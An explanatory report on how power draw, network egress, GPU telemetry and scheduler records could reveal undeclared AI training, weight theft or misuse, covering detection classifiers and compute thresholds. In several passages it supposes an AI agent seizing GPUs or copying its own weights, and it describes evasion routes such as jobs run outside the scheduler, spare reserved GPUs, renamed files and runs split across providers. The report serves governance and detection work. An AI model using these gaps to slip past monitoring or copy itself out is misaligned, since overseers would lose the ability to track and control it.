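# What power draw, network egress and chip telemetry can reveal about dangerous AI workloads

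## What runs in an AI data center, and what its staff can see

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses the computers on which companies train and run large AI models. Its staff continuously record how much electricity each part draws, how hot and how busy the chips are, and how much data moves between which machines. They use these readings to keep breakers from tripping, bill customers correctly and find broken hardware. People who work on AI regulation have asked whether the same readings could also reveal a dangerous use of the machines, such as an undeclared training run or the theft of a model.

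*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that firms renting out computing power already hold enough non-confidential information to tell roughly what type of work a customer is running and how much computation it uses, without looking at the customer's code or data. How far this is true depends on what the machines physically do and who can read which instruments.

### Training and inference

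Accelerators, usually NVIDIA GPUs, do most of the arithmetic in AI work. A node is a computer with one or more GPUs, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes. Clusters have become very large. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 GPUs in five buildings.

A trained model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A model with 229 billion weights, at four bits each, takes up roughly 115 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

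Training is computation that changes the weights, and it proceeds in steps that all have the same parts. In the forward pass, each GPU takes a batch of examples (for a language model, stretches of text) and computes the model's predictions from the current weights. A formula, the loss, turns the gap between the predictions and the right answers into a single number. In the backward pass the GPU works back through the same layers and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The GPUs have worked on different examples, so they now exchange their gradients over the network and average them. Then they update the weights, in the simplest form by the rule

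new weight = old weight − learning rate × averaged gradient

and the next step begins. (The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose.) Models too big for one GPU also force the chips to exchange intermediate results during the two passes.

No GPU can start the next step until the slowest one has delivered its share, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in lockstep. According to *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026), the chips run near their maximum rated power while they compute and draw much less while they wait for the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster's load falls by 80 to 95% within fractions of a second at the end of each step, which comes every few seconds. Less regular drops come when the job saves a copy of the weights to storage (a checkpoint), restarts or hits a fault. The regular repetition of the steps is the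 run's cadence. Ordinary cloud computing has no such cadence, because millions of small jobs start at different moments and their total power draw drifts over minutes or hours.

Accounts differ on the shape of the signal. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which looks at training from the power grid's side, describes a brief spike above a steady high load when gradients are exchanged. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a dip instead. The dip seems more likely, since the Meta engineers, who run such a cluster, also describe power falling sharply and then returning. Power draw changes rhythmically in both accounts, but a detector built to find spikes may be looking for the wrong pattern.

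Inference means running a finished model to produce output, without changing its weights. In the first stage, prefill, the GPUs process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, they generate the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token requires another pass through the weights in memory, so memory speed tends to limit how fast decode runs. Requests arrive when users send them, and thousands of inference servers don't have to wait for each other several times a minute. Some jobs combine training and inference. In reinforcement learning, now a common way to refine models, the model generates many answers and the developers' software then updates the weights according to how good they were, so a single job includes a lot of both.

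### Four groups of staff

Facility technicians look after power and cooling, and their screens don't show job names. At the Meta site, electricity passes from main switchboards of about 3 megawatts through smaller switchboards to panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts, and from there to the racks. A panel can supply about four GPU racks, or some 144 GPUs, according to Meta's planning figures, so one panel reading combines the power draw of many chips. The technicians also see the cooling load, which rises in summer whatever the computers are doing.

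Network and security staff work with firewall alerts and traffic records, which typically list the two addresses in a connection, the time and the number of bytes. They deal with two separate networks. At Meta, the back-end network links GPUs to each other at 800 gigabits per second per GPU and carries the data they exchange during training steps. The front-end network, at 200 gigabits per second per GPU, handles general connectivity. Egress, the traffic that leaves the data center or a protected part of it, would ordinarily go through the front-end network.

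Cluster administrators run the queue of jobs and watch the chips' telemetry, the readings that hardware reports about itself. NVIDIA's Run:ai is a typical product for managing shared clusters. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists counters for arithmetic units, memory and chip-to-chip links, which Run:ai adds up per GPU, per node and per workload. Administrators can therefore connect a busy chip with a job and, through the job records, with a user. They mostly take the job's purpose on trust. They may not even know how efficient the software is. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) say in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that only about 20% of workloads on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters had been set up to report their efficiency.

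The model's developers have the code, the training data, the prompts and the answers. They know what a job is supposed to do and can check whether it is doing that.

These divisions come more from rules and habit than from physical limits. Most large servers contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, for remote repairs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) note in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that a technician who logs in to it can get full access to everything in the server. An administrator who controls a server's operating system can also read what is in its memory. Staff usually don't see this content, because their employer or a contract forbids it or because nobody has built a tool to show it.

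### The instruments and how often they read

Monitoring tools use NVML, an NVIDIA library, to read power, temperature, memory use and utilization from the GPU itself. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects these readings across whole fleets and adds finer counters, such as the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix-multiplication units are active. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external power probe, gives the refresh rate of the chip's built-in power reading, and NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* gives the settings for the tool that exports DCGM's data.

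| Instrument | What one reading covers | Typical interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility billing meter | The whole site or building | 15 minutes or longer | Common practice |
| Switchboard and panel sensors | A few racks, up to part of a hall | 1 second in Meta's power-control software | Ardestani and colleagues |
| Rack power supply | One rack | A one-second average, logged every few seconds | Ardestani and colleagues |
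| NVML power reading | One GPU | About 0.1 second | *PowerSensor3* |
| DCGM counters, exported | One GPU | 30 seconds by default, 33 milliseconds if set so | NVIDIA |
| Traffic logs | One connection | One record per connection, or one every minute or few | Common practice |

The intervals matter because a rhythm only shows up in a series of readings if there are more than two readings per cycle. A training step of four seconds needs a reading at least every two seconds. The rack supply is borderline, and DCGM's export at its default setting is far too slow: the cadence disappears and only an average level remains. *Forced Oscillations* also describes a faster ripple of 5 to 30 cycles per second inside the high-power part of each step. Catching that would take more than 10 to 60 readings a second, which the NVML power reading doesn't supply. (The load profiles in that paper are idealized ones,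 which its authors used for want of real measurements.)

Averaging also hides brief changes in power draw. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested 70 GPUs, found that the standard power reading on NVIDIA's H100 chip is an average over a full second, while the "instant" option averages over 25 milliseconds. If a new instant value arrives only every 100 milliseconds, three quarters of the time goes unmeasured. Readings can also be inaccurate. Meta's rack power supplies consistently overstated the power their racks drew, and its engineers corrected for this by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which was close to the panel sensors' measurements.

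### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring service

An operator (whoever controls the machines and their software) can easily collect telemetry with current tools such as NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026 (Pinkston, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring*). The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each GPU server. The agent gathers readings on the server, its GPUs, the links between them and the network, and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA offers this free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its recent data-center chips. It describes the agent as read-only and limited to machine telemetry and state data, and has published the source code so that customers can check.

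NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a service that shows operators graphs of each machine's utilization, temperature and power, along with its software versions and a list of alerts. Operators can group machines by site or country. The service keeps the data for 365 days by default, so they can review earlier records if somebody becomes suspicious. It also runs a daily integrity check on newer chips, in which the GPU signs a description of its configuration and NVIDIA compares that with the expected values. This check is meant to catch tampered or outdated firmware, and it doesn't identify the job on the chip.

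Fleet Intelligence is a maintenance tool and would need some adapting to work as a safety monitor. The utilization alert NVIDIA mentions is for *low* utilization, because idle chips waste money. An intruder's job on an idle GPU would raise utilization, making that alert less likely to trigger. Users can set up other alerts, but they have to anticipate what to look for. NVIDIA also described the service as opt-in when it first announced it, so whoever controls the server decides whether the agent runs.

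### From the laboratory's own site to the landlord

When an AI laboratory runs its own data center, all four groups may work for the same company, which can then bring their readings together. Meta's power-control software, for instance, combines the load on each switchboard or panel with the size of the jobs it powers, so that the software can spare the biggest training runs when power is short. Staff can also ask the developers about a reading that looks odd.

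At a cloud provider, the developers work for the customer. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and categorized the data such firms hold. Billing records show which hardware a customer rented and for how long, and are hard for a customer to falsify. Providers also routinely collect data on power draw and traffic between nodes, and some collect the chips' own utilization figures. Cloud services are typically designed so that the provider cannot inspect or keep a customer's code, data or training settings.

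Providers cannot always read chip telemetry directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that when a provider hands an entire GPU to a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that behaves like a separate one), only the driver inside that virtual machine can use the GPU. To get chip readings, the provider then has to rely on the management controller or on the customer's willingness to run a monitoring agent.

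Billing records alone let a provider calculate an upper limit on the training a customer could have done: chips × peak speed × utilization × time. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. At the peak speed Pedersen and colleagues give for the H100 at 16-bit precision, 989 trillion operations per second, the same run would need closer to 38,000. Very few customers rent on either scale, so the provider can at least identify which customers to question.

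Responsibility for network traffic is split between provider and customer. The provider operates the firewalls and meters data entering and leaving, sometimes to bill for it, while the customer manages the inbound and outbound traffic of its own nodes. If a model were stolen over the network, the provider might therefore measure the entire transfer but have no particular reason to object to it.

A landlord who rents out space, power and cooling can see even less. The tenant owns the servers, runs the job queue and often buys its own network connection. The landlord can monitor only the upper part of the electrical system, the cooling plant and a record of who entered the building. A verifier, an outside party that checks the operator's account of what the machines do, may have no instruments of its own and depend on what the operator hands over. The hardest case in *Timing and Memory Telemetry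 on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) is one where both the server and the GPU's firmware may have been altered, so no reading from either can be trusted.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data on the network and on disks. A traffic log still records where an encrypted transfer went, when, and how big it was, but not whether the file was a set of weights or a film. However, an ordinary server keeps prompts, answers and weights unencrypted in memory while it processes them.

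Confidential computing closes that gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it currently works. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys that the host system never holds. Data sent to the GPU and between GPUs is also encrypted. Before the customer sends any secrets, the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, and the customer checks it, a process called attestation. On Hopper, the previous generation of chips, traffic over direct GPU-to-GPU links was unencrypted (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025).

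Full confidential mode limits what anyone monitoring a GPU can see. According to NVIDIA's account of the H100, the GPU disables its performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them as a side channel, a physical effect of computation that carries information about it. This suggests that the counters reveal something worth hiding. The management controller receives only anonymous information about the card's health.

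Confidential mode leaves other signals visible to the provider. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that the host still launches the virtual machines, assigns the GPUs and, on some systems, runs the switches that connect them. The provider therefore still knows how many chips a customer has and for how long. It can also measure power draw, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode left energy use unchanged or slightly lower. They also found that it reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference and 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs. Their employer, Confidential.ai, is a vendor in this field and has an interest in low numbers. They tested only one server, so the loss for a training run across thousands of nodes is unknown. If it stays at 10% or more, many developers will probably leave the mode off for large training runs, so the counters will stay on.

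### What counts as a dangerous workload

"Dangerous workload" can mean three different things, and the instruments bear on them very unequally.

One kind of dangerous workload is undeclared or prohibited training, which means training a model without telling a party that is entitled to know, or training one that a rule forbids. The physical signs of training matter most here: the cadence in the power draw, steady high utilization, regular traffic on the back-end network, and a large number of chips held for weeks. Heim and colleagues also expected large training runs to exchange little data with the outside world. Legal training looks the same, so these signs become evidence only when compared with the declared work, meaning the workloads that the operator or customer says are running.

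Another is the theft or self-copying of weights. An intruder or an employee may copy the model out, or a model that can operate a computer may copy its own weights to another machine. Copying a file takes very little computation, so it barely affects power draw or chip counters. The obvious places to look are network egress and the records of who opened the stored weights. If the copy then runs on other machines in the same fleet, it needs GPUs, and an administrator might notice chips that are busy without a matching job in the queue.

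The last is harmful or unauthorized action by a running model, such as an agent that breaks into another company's systems, or a customer who uses a model to plan an attack. On the chips this is ordinary inference, with the same prefill and decode whether the tokens spell out a recipe or malware. Among staff who can't read the content, the network and security teams are best placed to detect or stop such actions, because an agent that acts on the outside world has to open connections to it, and a firewall can log or block them. They lose this advantage when the harm is in the text of an answer to an ordinary user.

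## Utilization, job records and unscheduled training runs

An undeclared training run still needs chips, and on a shared cluster a program called a scheduler allocates them. Administrators can compare the scheduler's records with the chips' telemetry. If they do not match, someone may be using GPUs without permission, although there is usually a more ordinary explanation.

### How a scheduler assigns chips

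SchedMD's *Overview* describes how Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, works. A user submits a script as a job, requests resources such as 64 GPUs for 12 hours, and names the account to charge. The job joins a queue called a partition, which is a group of nodes with its own limits on job size, running time and who may use it. Slurm gives nodes to the highest-priority jobs until no nodes are free. A small program on each node then starts the work and reports its status. Administrators can also create a reservation, which sets nodes aside in advance for a particular group.

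Slurm can save a record of every job in a database. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that reads these records, lists more than a hundred fields. The relevant ones are the user and account, the submission, start and end times, the names of the nodes, the resources Slurm allocated, the command the user typed, the number of restarts and how the job ended. The user picks the job's name, and Slurm saves the job's script only if administrators have switched that option on. The record is therefore good evidence of who held which machines and when, but not of what they did with them.

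A long training run may appear as many separate jobs. Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer, limits jobs to 48 hours, so a 100-day run would leave at least 50 records. An auditor has to add these up by account and guess which ones belong to the same model, because Slurm has no field for the model.

### Busy chips without a booking

Telemetry doesn't normally include a job number. In *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (2026), Cankur had to match telemetry to jobs for the Perlmutter supercomputer, which has 1,792 GPU nodes with four NVIDIA A100 chips each. Every ten seconds, the monitoring system recorded each GPU's counters with the time, the node and the GPU's identifier. Cankur then looked up which job the Slurm scheduler had running on that node at that time. One dataset covers 345,154 jobs from August to December 2023, and another covers 75,703 jobs from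 March 2025.

Cankur was studying performance and discarded readings that matched no job. Someone looking for unscheduled runs would keep those readings and investigate any that showed busy chips, which would require a cut-off for "busy". KempnerPulse, a monitoring dashboard, classifies a GPU as idle when its main activity measures are all below 5% and it is moving no data to or from the host computer, according to the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*. A simple alarm could go off when a GPU stays above that level for ten minutes with no job recorded on its node.

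Somebody with administrator rights can start a run on a GPU without booking it. They can log in to a node and start a program without going through Slurm, or take the node out of the scheduler's pool, supposedly for repairs, and use it in the meantime. An intruder, or an AI agent that has taken over GPUs for its own purposes, could do the same with stolen rights.

If an employee books an unapproved run through the scheduler in the normal way, the job records will match the telemetry. Only a list of approved projects, with the accounts and chip-hours allotted to each, would show that something is wrong. A cloud provider can also check telemetry against invoices, since GPUs that draw full power while no customer is paying for them need an explanation.

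Most mismatches will have innocent causes, such as restarts. When a node fails, Slurm can put the job back in the queue, which resets its submission time. By default, sacct shows only the latest record for each job number. An investigator who doesn't know this may find chips that were busy on Monday and a job that apparently began on Tuesday. According to Slurm's manual, searching by node is also unreliable if administrators added or removed nodes while jobs were running.

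Tests are another cause, because technicians run new or repaired chips at full load to see whether they fail. Cankur excluded jobs from staff accounts because they often involve maintenance, testing or debugging. A security team couldn't safely exclude them, since staff are best placed to start a run outside the scheduler. The team would need to check the tests against a maintenance log.

Labels can also be wrong. Cankur looked for machine-learning jobs in the 2023 data by searching the submission commands for 18 words, such as "training", "pytorch" and "transformer", and identified 2.62% of jobs this way. Cankur warns that the search misses machine-learning jobs without these words and catches other jobs that contain them. Users also mislabel jobs through carelessness, and someone who wants to hide a training run from such a search can simply rename a file.

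Idle reservations produce the opposite mismatch, in which chips are booked but not busy. Perlmutter's scheduler allocates whole nodes, so a user who needs one GPU gets four. Among the jobs that used their GPUs very unevenly, 51% left three quarters of their GPUs underused, and nearly all of these jobs had four GPUs and ran on one. This waste is probably not a sign of wrongdoing, but an intruder could run a program on the three spare GPUs, and a check that matches readings by node and time would attribute its activity to the legitimate job. To detect the program, the check would have to examine each GPU separately or compare the job with the same user's earlier jobs.

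### Why high utilization is weak evidence

GPUs are expensive, so their owners want them busy. According to NVIDIA guidance quoted by the Kempner Institute, a GPU's processing blocks should be active at least 80% of the time. NVIDIA calls this level "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective use and says that activity below 50% probably means the chip is being used inefficiently. Most chips in a well-run cluster will therefore show high activity.

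High GPU activity doesn't distinguish training from inference either. KempnerPulse labels a GPU "tensor-heavy compute" when its matrix-multiplication units are active at least 50% of the time and its processing blocks at least 60%. According to its documentation, such a GPU could be running training or large-scale inference. Classifiers that combine more readings can separate the two better than a single utilization figure can.

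In Cankur's 2023 comparison of jobs on Perlmutter, jobs that averaged at least 70% utilization accounted for about three quarters of machine-learning GPU-hours and under a tenth of other GPU-hours. The other jobs still made up roughly 40% of all GPU-hours at that level, because they used far more GPU-hours overall. These shares are rough because the job labels come from the same keyword search. A commercial AI cluster would be a harder case, because nearly all its jobs are machine learning.

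High utilization is only weak evidence that a job is unauthorized. Suppose that every unauthorized run keeps its chips above 70% utilization and that half of all permitted work does too. A high reading then doubles the odds that a given job is unauthorized. If the odds were 1 to 10,000 before, they are now 1 to 5,000. A busy GPU with no booking is much stronger evidence once restarts and tests have been ruled out, because other permitted work rarely runs without a booking.

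### Counting operations

Utilization is more useful for estimating how large a run was, with the formula from the previous section (chips × peak rate × utilization × time). Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations on NVIDIA H100s. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and 40% utilization is plausible for a well-run job. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

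so the run needs about 29,000 chips. Eight chips that fine-tune a model (train a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples) for one day do about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations. This is roughly 1/360,000 of the large run.

"Utilization" in this formula means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic throughput that the job achieves. Most monitoring tools use "GPU utilization" to mean the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, however little of the chip it used. A training job can easily show 95% on that measure while achieving 40% of peak throughput, so putting 0.95 into the formula would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of 2.4.

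The peak rate needs the same care because it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Cankur lists 19.5 trillion operations a second for the A100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 311.9 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic on its matrix units, a sixteenfold difference. On the H100, going from 16 to 8 bits roughly doubles the peak. A provider that doesn't know which format a customer uses could misestimate the compute used in a modern training run by a factor of two, which matters mainly when the total is near a legal limit.

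The table applies the formula to runs of different sizes, again assuming H100s at 40% utilization. The last column compares them with the 83,000-GPU Meta site from the previous section.

| Chips | Days | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ | Share of the site's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1/360,000 | 0.01% |
| 64 | 7 | 1.5 × 10²² | 1/6,500 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1/100 | 1.2% |
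| 2,900 | 100 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1/10 | 3.5% |
| 29,000 | 100 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 35% |

The run in the bottom row uses a third of such a site for three months, so the site's operators would notice it from its size alone, and a cloud provider would see it on the invoice. A run that uses a thousand chips for a month should also stand out, provided somebody compares bookings with approved projects. The runs in the top two rows are too small to distinguish from ordinary jobs. A few chips are enough to fine-tune a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, or to run a stolen model, so this kind of accounting can't find some of the workloads that worry people most.

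### Which legal thresholds apply now

The 10²⁶-operation figure comes from US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Besides imposing a reporting duty on developers, the order required the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models using that much computation. No federal law has replaced these duties, but state law still uses the figure.

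California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

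The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. This requirement has applied since August 2025. On the assumptions above, 2,900 H100s would pass the EU threshold in 100 days.

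All three laws put the duty on the developer, and none requires a cloud provider to measure its customers' training runs. The laws count operations per model, while providers keep records per customer and schedulers keep them per job. A company that trains a model in March and fine-tunes it in June has to add up the operations from both runs. An outsider with complete job records for both months could do this only if they knew that the second job started from the first one's weights.

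### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim and colleagues wrote their proposal while the executive order was still in force, so its legal part is out of date, but their main idea doesn't depend on the order. They compare cloud providers to banks, which keep customer records, verify identities and sometimes refuse transactions. Record keeping is the least demanding of these roles because the provider already has most of the data and only has to store it. If something goes wrong later, investigators can use the records to find out who had the chips.

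Checking what a customer is doing takes more effort. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider begin by listing the few hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It would verify the identity of anyone who requests one and ask them to declare what they plan to run. Automated checks would then compare the declaration with measurements from the cluster, and staff would follow up on unclear cases.

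Declarations help because the compute formula gives only an upper limit for any single model. A customer who rents enough chips for 10²⁶ operations may have trained one very large model, trained ten smaller ones or served chatbot users the whole time, and the invoice would be the same in each case. A declaration gives the provider a specific claim to test. If the customer declares ten separate training jobs, for example, the provider can check whether those jobs exchanged data.

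Customers can lie to a provider about names, addresses and other personal details. They can also disguise a job by changing its power draw or network pattern, but Heim and colleagues expect this to make the job slower and more expensive. The hardware and hours on the bill are much harder to falsify, so billing data are the best place to start, even though they are the crudest data the provider has.

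### Runs split across providers

A customer who wants to stay under a reporting limit can divide the work. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, where somebody breaks up a large payment so that no part triggers a report. A single provider can usually detect this by adding up a customer's use across its data centers, as long as it knows which accounts belong together. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend checking who ultimately owns or controls a company that rents at this scale.

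Splitting a run between providers is harder to catch. The customer can train for a while at one provider, save a checkpoint and continue from it at the next, so it doesn't need to link distant data centers during training. In the example above, five providers could each supply 29,000 chips for 20 days. Each would count 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the American limit, so none would see a run large enough to report.

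Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. In this example, every provider would see about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, the same rate as in the unsplit run. If providers had to question any customer at or above that rate, they would catch all five parts after a day or two. The customer could respond by renting fewer chips, but the project would take longer and the customer would still have to obtain those chips.

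They also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting impractical. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the limit is just above today's largest models, the next generation would have to be spread over more than ten providers, and few firms can supply clusters of this size. The argument is convincing for a run of 10²⁷ operations but much weaker for one of 1.5 × 10²⁶, which two providers could split while each stayed under the limit. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so over time more capable models will fall below any fixed threshold. Providers could share data on large customers to detect split runs, but these data are commercially sensitive, and Heim and colleagues note that sharing them could raise antitrust problems.

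None of this helps much when a developer owns its data centers, as several of the largest do. No outside provider then counts the chips or questions the developer's declarations. The developer and the provider are the same company, and it has an interest in saying nothing. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections and direct inspections by a regulator. The company would still control the job database, the billing system and the monitoring software, so an inspector would want at least one measurement that the company cannot edit.

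## Classifying workloads from chip telemetry

Eight chips fine-tuning a model overnight don't stand out in billing records, but their telemetry might still show what kind of work they are doing. A classifier is a program that uses measurements to sort workloads into categories, such as training and inference. Researchers usually build one by fitting a statistical model to readings from jobs whose category they already know, then test it on other jobs.

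### Earlier classifiers

Much of the early work used logs from the MIT SuperCloud, a research cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss et al., 2021) published records of the cluster's jobs, including their processor, GPU and memory use, to help others run data centers more efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen et al., 2022) labelled 3,430 jobs, each of which trained one of 26 neural network designs. The data included about nine readings a second from seven sensors on each GPU, covering utilization, memory, temperature and power. The paper's best classifier identified the right design 93% of the time from one minute of data in the middle of a job. The best result from the first minute was 83%, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

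Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream*, raised the accuracy to 95%. They divided each job into 100 or 1,000 segments and gave the classifier the average or the spread of the readings in each, so it used data from the whole job. They seem to have split the data into training and test sets by GPU rather than by job. Readings from two GPUs working on the same job could then end up in different sets, which would make the test easier.

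The 95% figure doesn't show that cloud providers could tell training from inference, because all the labelled jobs were training jobs. People who write about AI regulation often cite it as a sign that providers could recognize AI work, but Heim and colleagues doubt that such results would hold in a commercial data center. Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware, and customers' jobs vary much more. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

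*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem, detecting software that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. ("HPC" here stands for hardware performance counters, which count events inside a processor.) A mining program repeats one algorithm, so certain events, such as failed lookups in the processor's fast memory, occur in characteristic proportions. The team counted 28 kinds of event ten times a second while two laptops mined 11 currencies or did 11 ordinary tasks, such as video calls and games. Five seconds of data were enough for near-perfect classification. However, the readings came from the laptops' main processors, not GPUs.

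None of these researchers tested their classifiers against someone trying to disguise the work. Gangwal and colleagues recognized that miners could disguise their activity but assumed they wouldn't, because doing so uses computing power and so reduces profit. That assumption is reasonable for criminals who only want free computation, but a developer hiding a forbidden training run might accept a considerable slowdown.

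### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, set out to test what happens when somebody does hide. (Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors international limits on AI training.) They read nine NVML counters once a second:

- utilization, here the share of time in which any program was running on the chip
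- memory utilization, the share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the arithmetic units and of the memory (two counters)
- data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and its host computer (two counters)

According to Rahman and Tajdari, reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the job down. None of them contains code, data or weights.

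The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these runs, 446 were ordinary training, 421 were disguised training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 were mostly scientific computing, cryptomining, video work and idle chips. The training runs used models with up to 70 billion weights. Each run used at most eight GPUs, all in one node.

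The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each (1,404 runs in about 65 hours), so much of the data comes from jobs that had only just started. Someone monitoring a month-long training run would nearly always see the middle of it. The MIT results suggest that the middle of a job may be easier to classify, but it would lack any clues from startup.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are genuine and that whoever runs the classifier can get them. The next section examines the first assumption. As for the second, a cloud provider may need the customer's cooperation to get the readings.

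### How the features separate training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long for their main results, and calculated 166 numbers, called features, from each window. The classifier uses only these features as input.

Most of the features (117) are summary statistics, 13 for each of the nine counters, such as the average, the maximum and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). Training repeats the same calculation on batches of the same size, so one stretch of readings looks much like the next. Readings from a chip that answers requests tend to be more uneven, because requests arrive irregularly and some need much longer answers than others. The averages are more useful for distinguishing AI from other work, because AI jobs tend to use a lot of memory and power.

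Another 15 features measure rhythm by autocorrelation, which compares a series of readings with a delayed copy of itself:

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ (xₜ − m)²

Here xₜ is the reading at second t, m is the average over the window and k is the delay in seconds. The result is close to 1 if readings k seconds apart rise and fall together, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Rahman and Tajdari calculated it for utilization, power and memory use at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. A training run with five-second steps would have higher values at 5 and 10 seconds than at 2. When a chip serves requests that arrive at random, no delay should stand out. A related feature uses a Fourier transform to split the power readings into regular waves and find the strongest.

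With one reading a second, neither method can properly capture a cycle shorter than two seconds. Small training jobs often have steps shorter than that, so in many of these runs the features probably reflected something slower, such as the start of each new pass through the training data. The steps of a very large run, which last several seconds, might be easier to detect.

Several features track memory use over time. During training, a GPU holds the weights, the gradients, the optimizer state and the intermediate results for the backward pass. Memory use climbs during the first steps and then levels off, because every later step needs about the same amount. During inference, the weights load once, and memory use can then grow as the chip stores intermediate results for each token of a conversation. The classifier uses the slope of memory use, the change in the first 30 seconds and the time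 it takes to level off. These features are weaker evidence in practice, because much of the software for serving language models reserves memory in advance, which makes its memory use flat too.

Some features combine counters, such as the ratio of power to utilization. Two chips can both show 100% utilization while one does dense arithmetic and the other mostly waits for memory, as in decode. The first draws more power because its arithmetic units are busier, so its ratio is higher. PCIe traffic can help because training needs a constant supply of new examples from the host, whereas a text prompt is tiny. Rahman and Tajdari also found the correlation between power and memory use helpful, presumably because both follow the same loop in training.

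The last features measure idle time, through the share of the window in which the chip is working and how often it switches between busy and idle. A chip that serves one user waits between requests, while a chip used for training is rarely idle for long. However, Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test services with many simultaneous users. Such a service can group requests to keep its chips almost always busy, and commercial providers run most of their inference this way. The classifier may well raise more false alarms on these services than it did in the experiment.

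### From features to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari fed the features into a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount, then votes "training" or "not training". The software builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples, so the trees make different mistakes. Averaging their votes gives a probability that the window comes from a training job.

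Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds them up, reached 89.8% accuracy, against 98.2% for the forest. This suggests combinations of features matter. Steady power, for example, could indicate one type of workload when memory use is climbing and another when it is flat.

The version they propose for actual use has two forests. The first uses every feature to decide whether the job is AI. If it is, the second decides whether it is training or inference, without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Those levels depend heavily on the chip and model, so a classifier that relied on them could misclassify jobs on unfamiliar hardware.

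### Accuracy

Rahman and Tajdari split the runs into five groups, keeping all windows from one run in the same group, and tested the classifier on each group after fitting it to the other four. It labelled 98.2% of the 26,496 windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of windows from training workloads (its "recall") and wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows from other work. At that rate, staff who watch thousands of chips would soon face many false alarms. Accuracy was almost the same, 98.15%, with windows of only five seconds.

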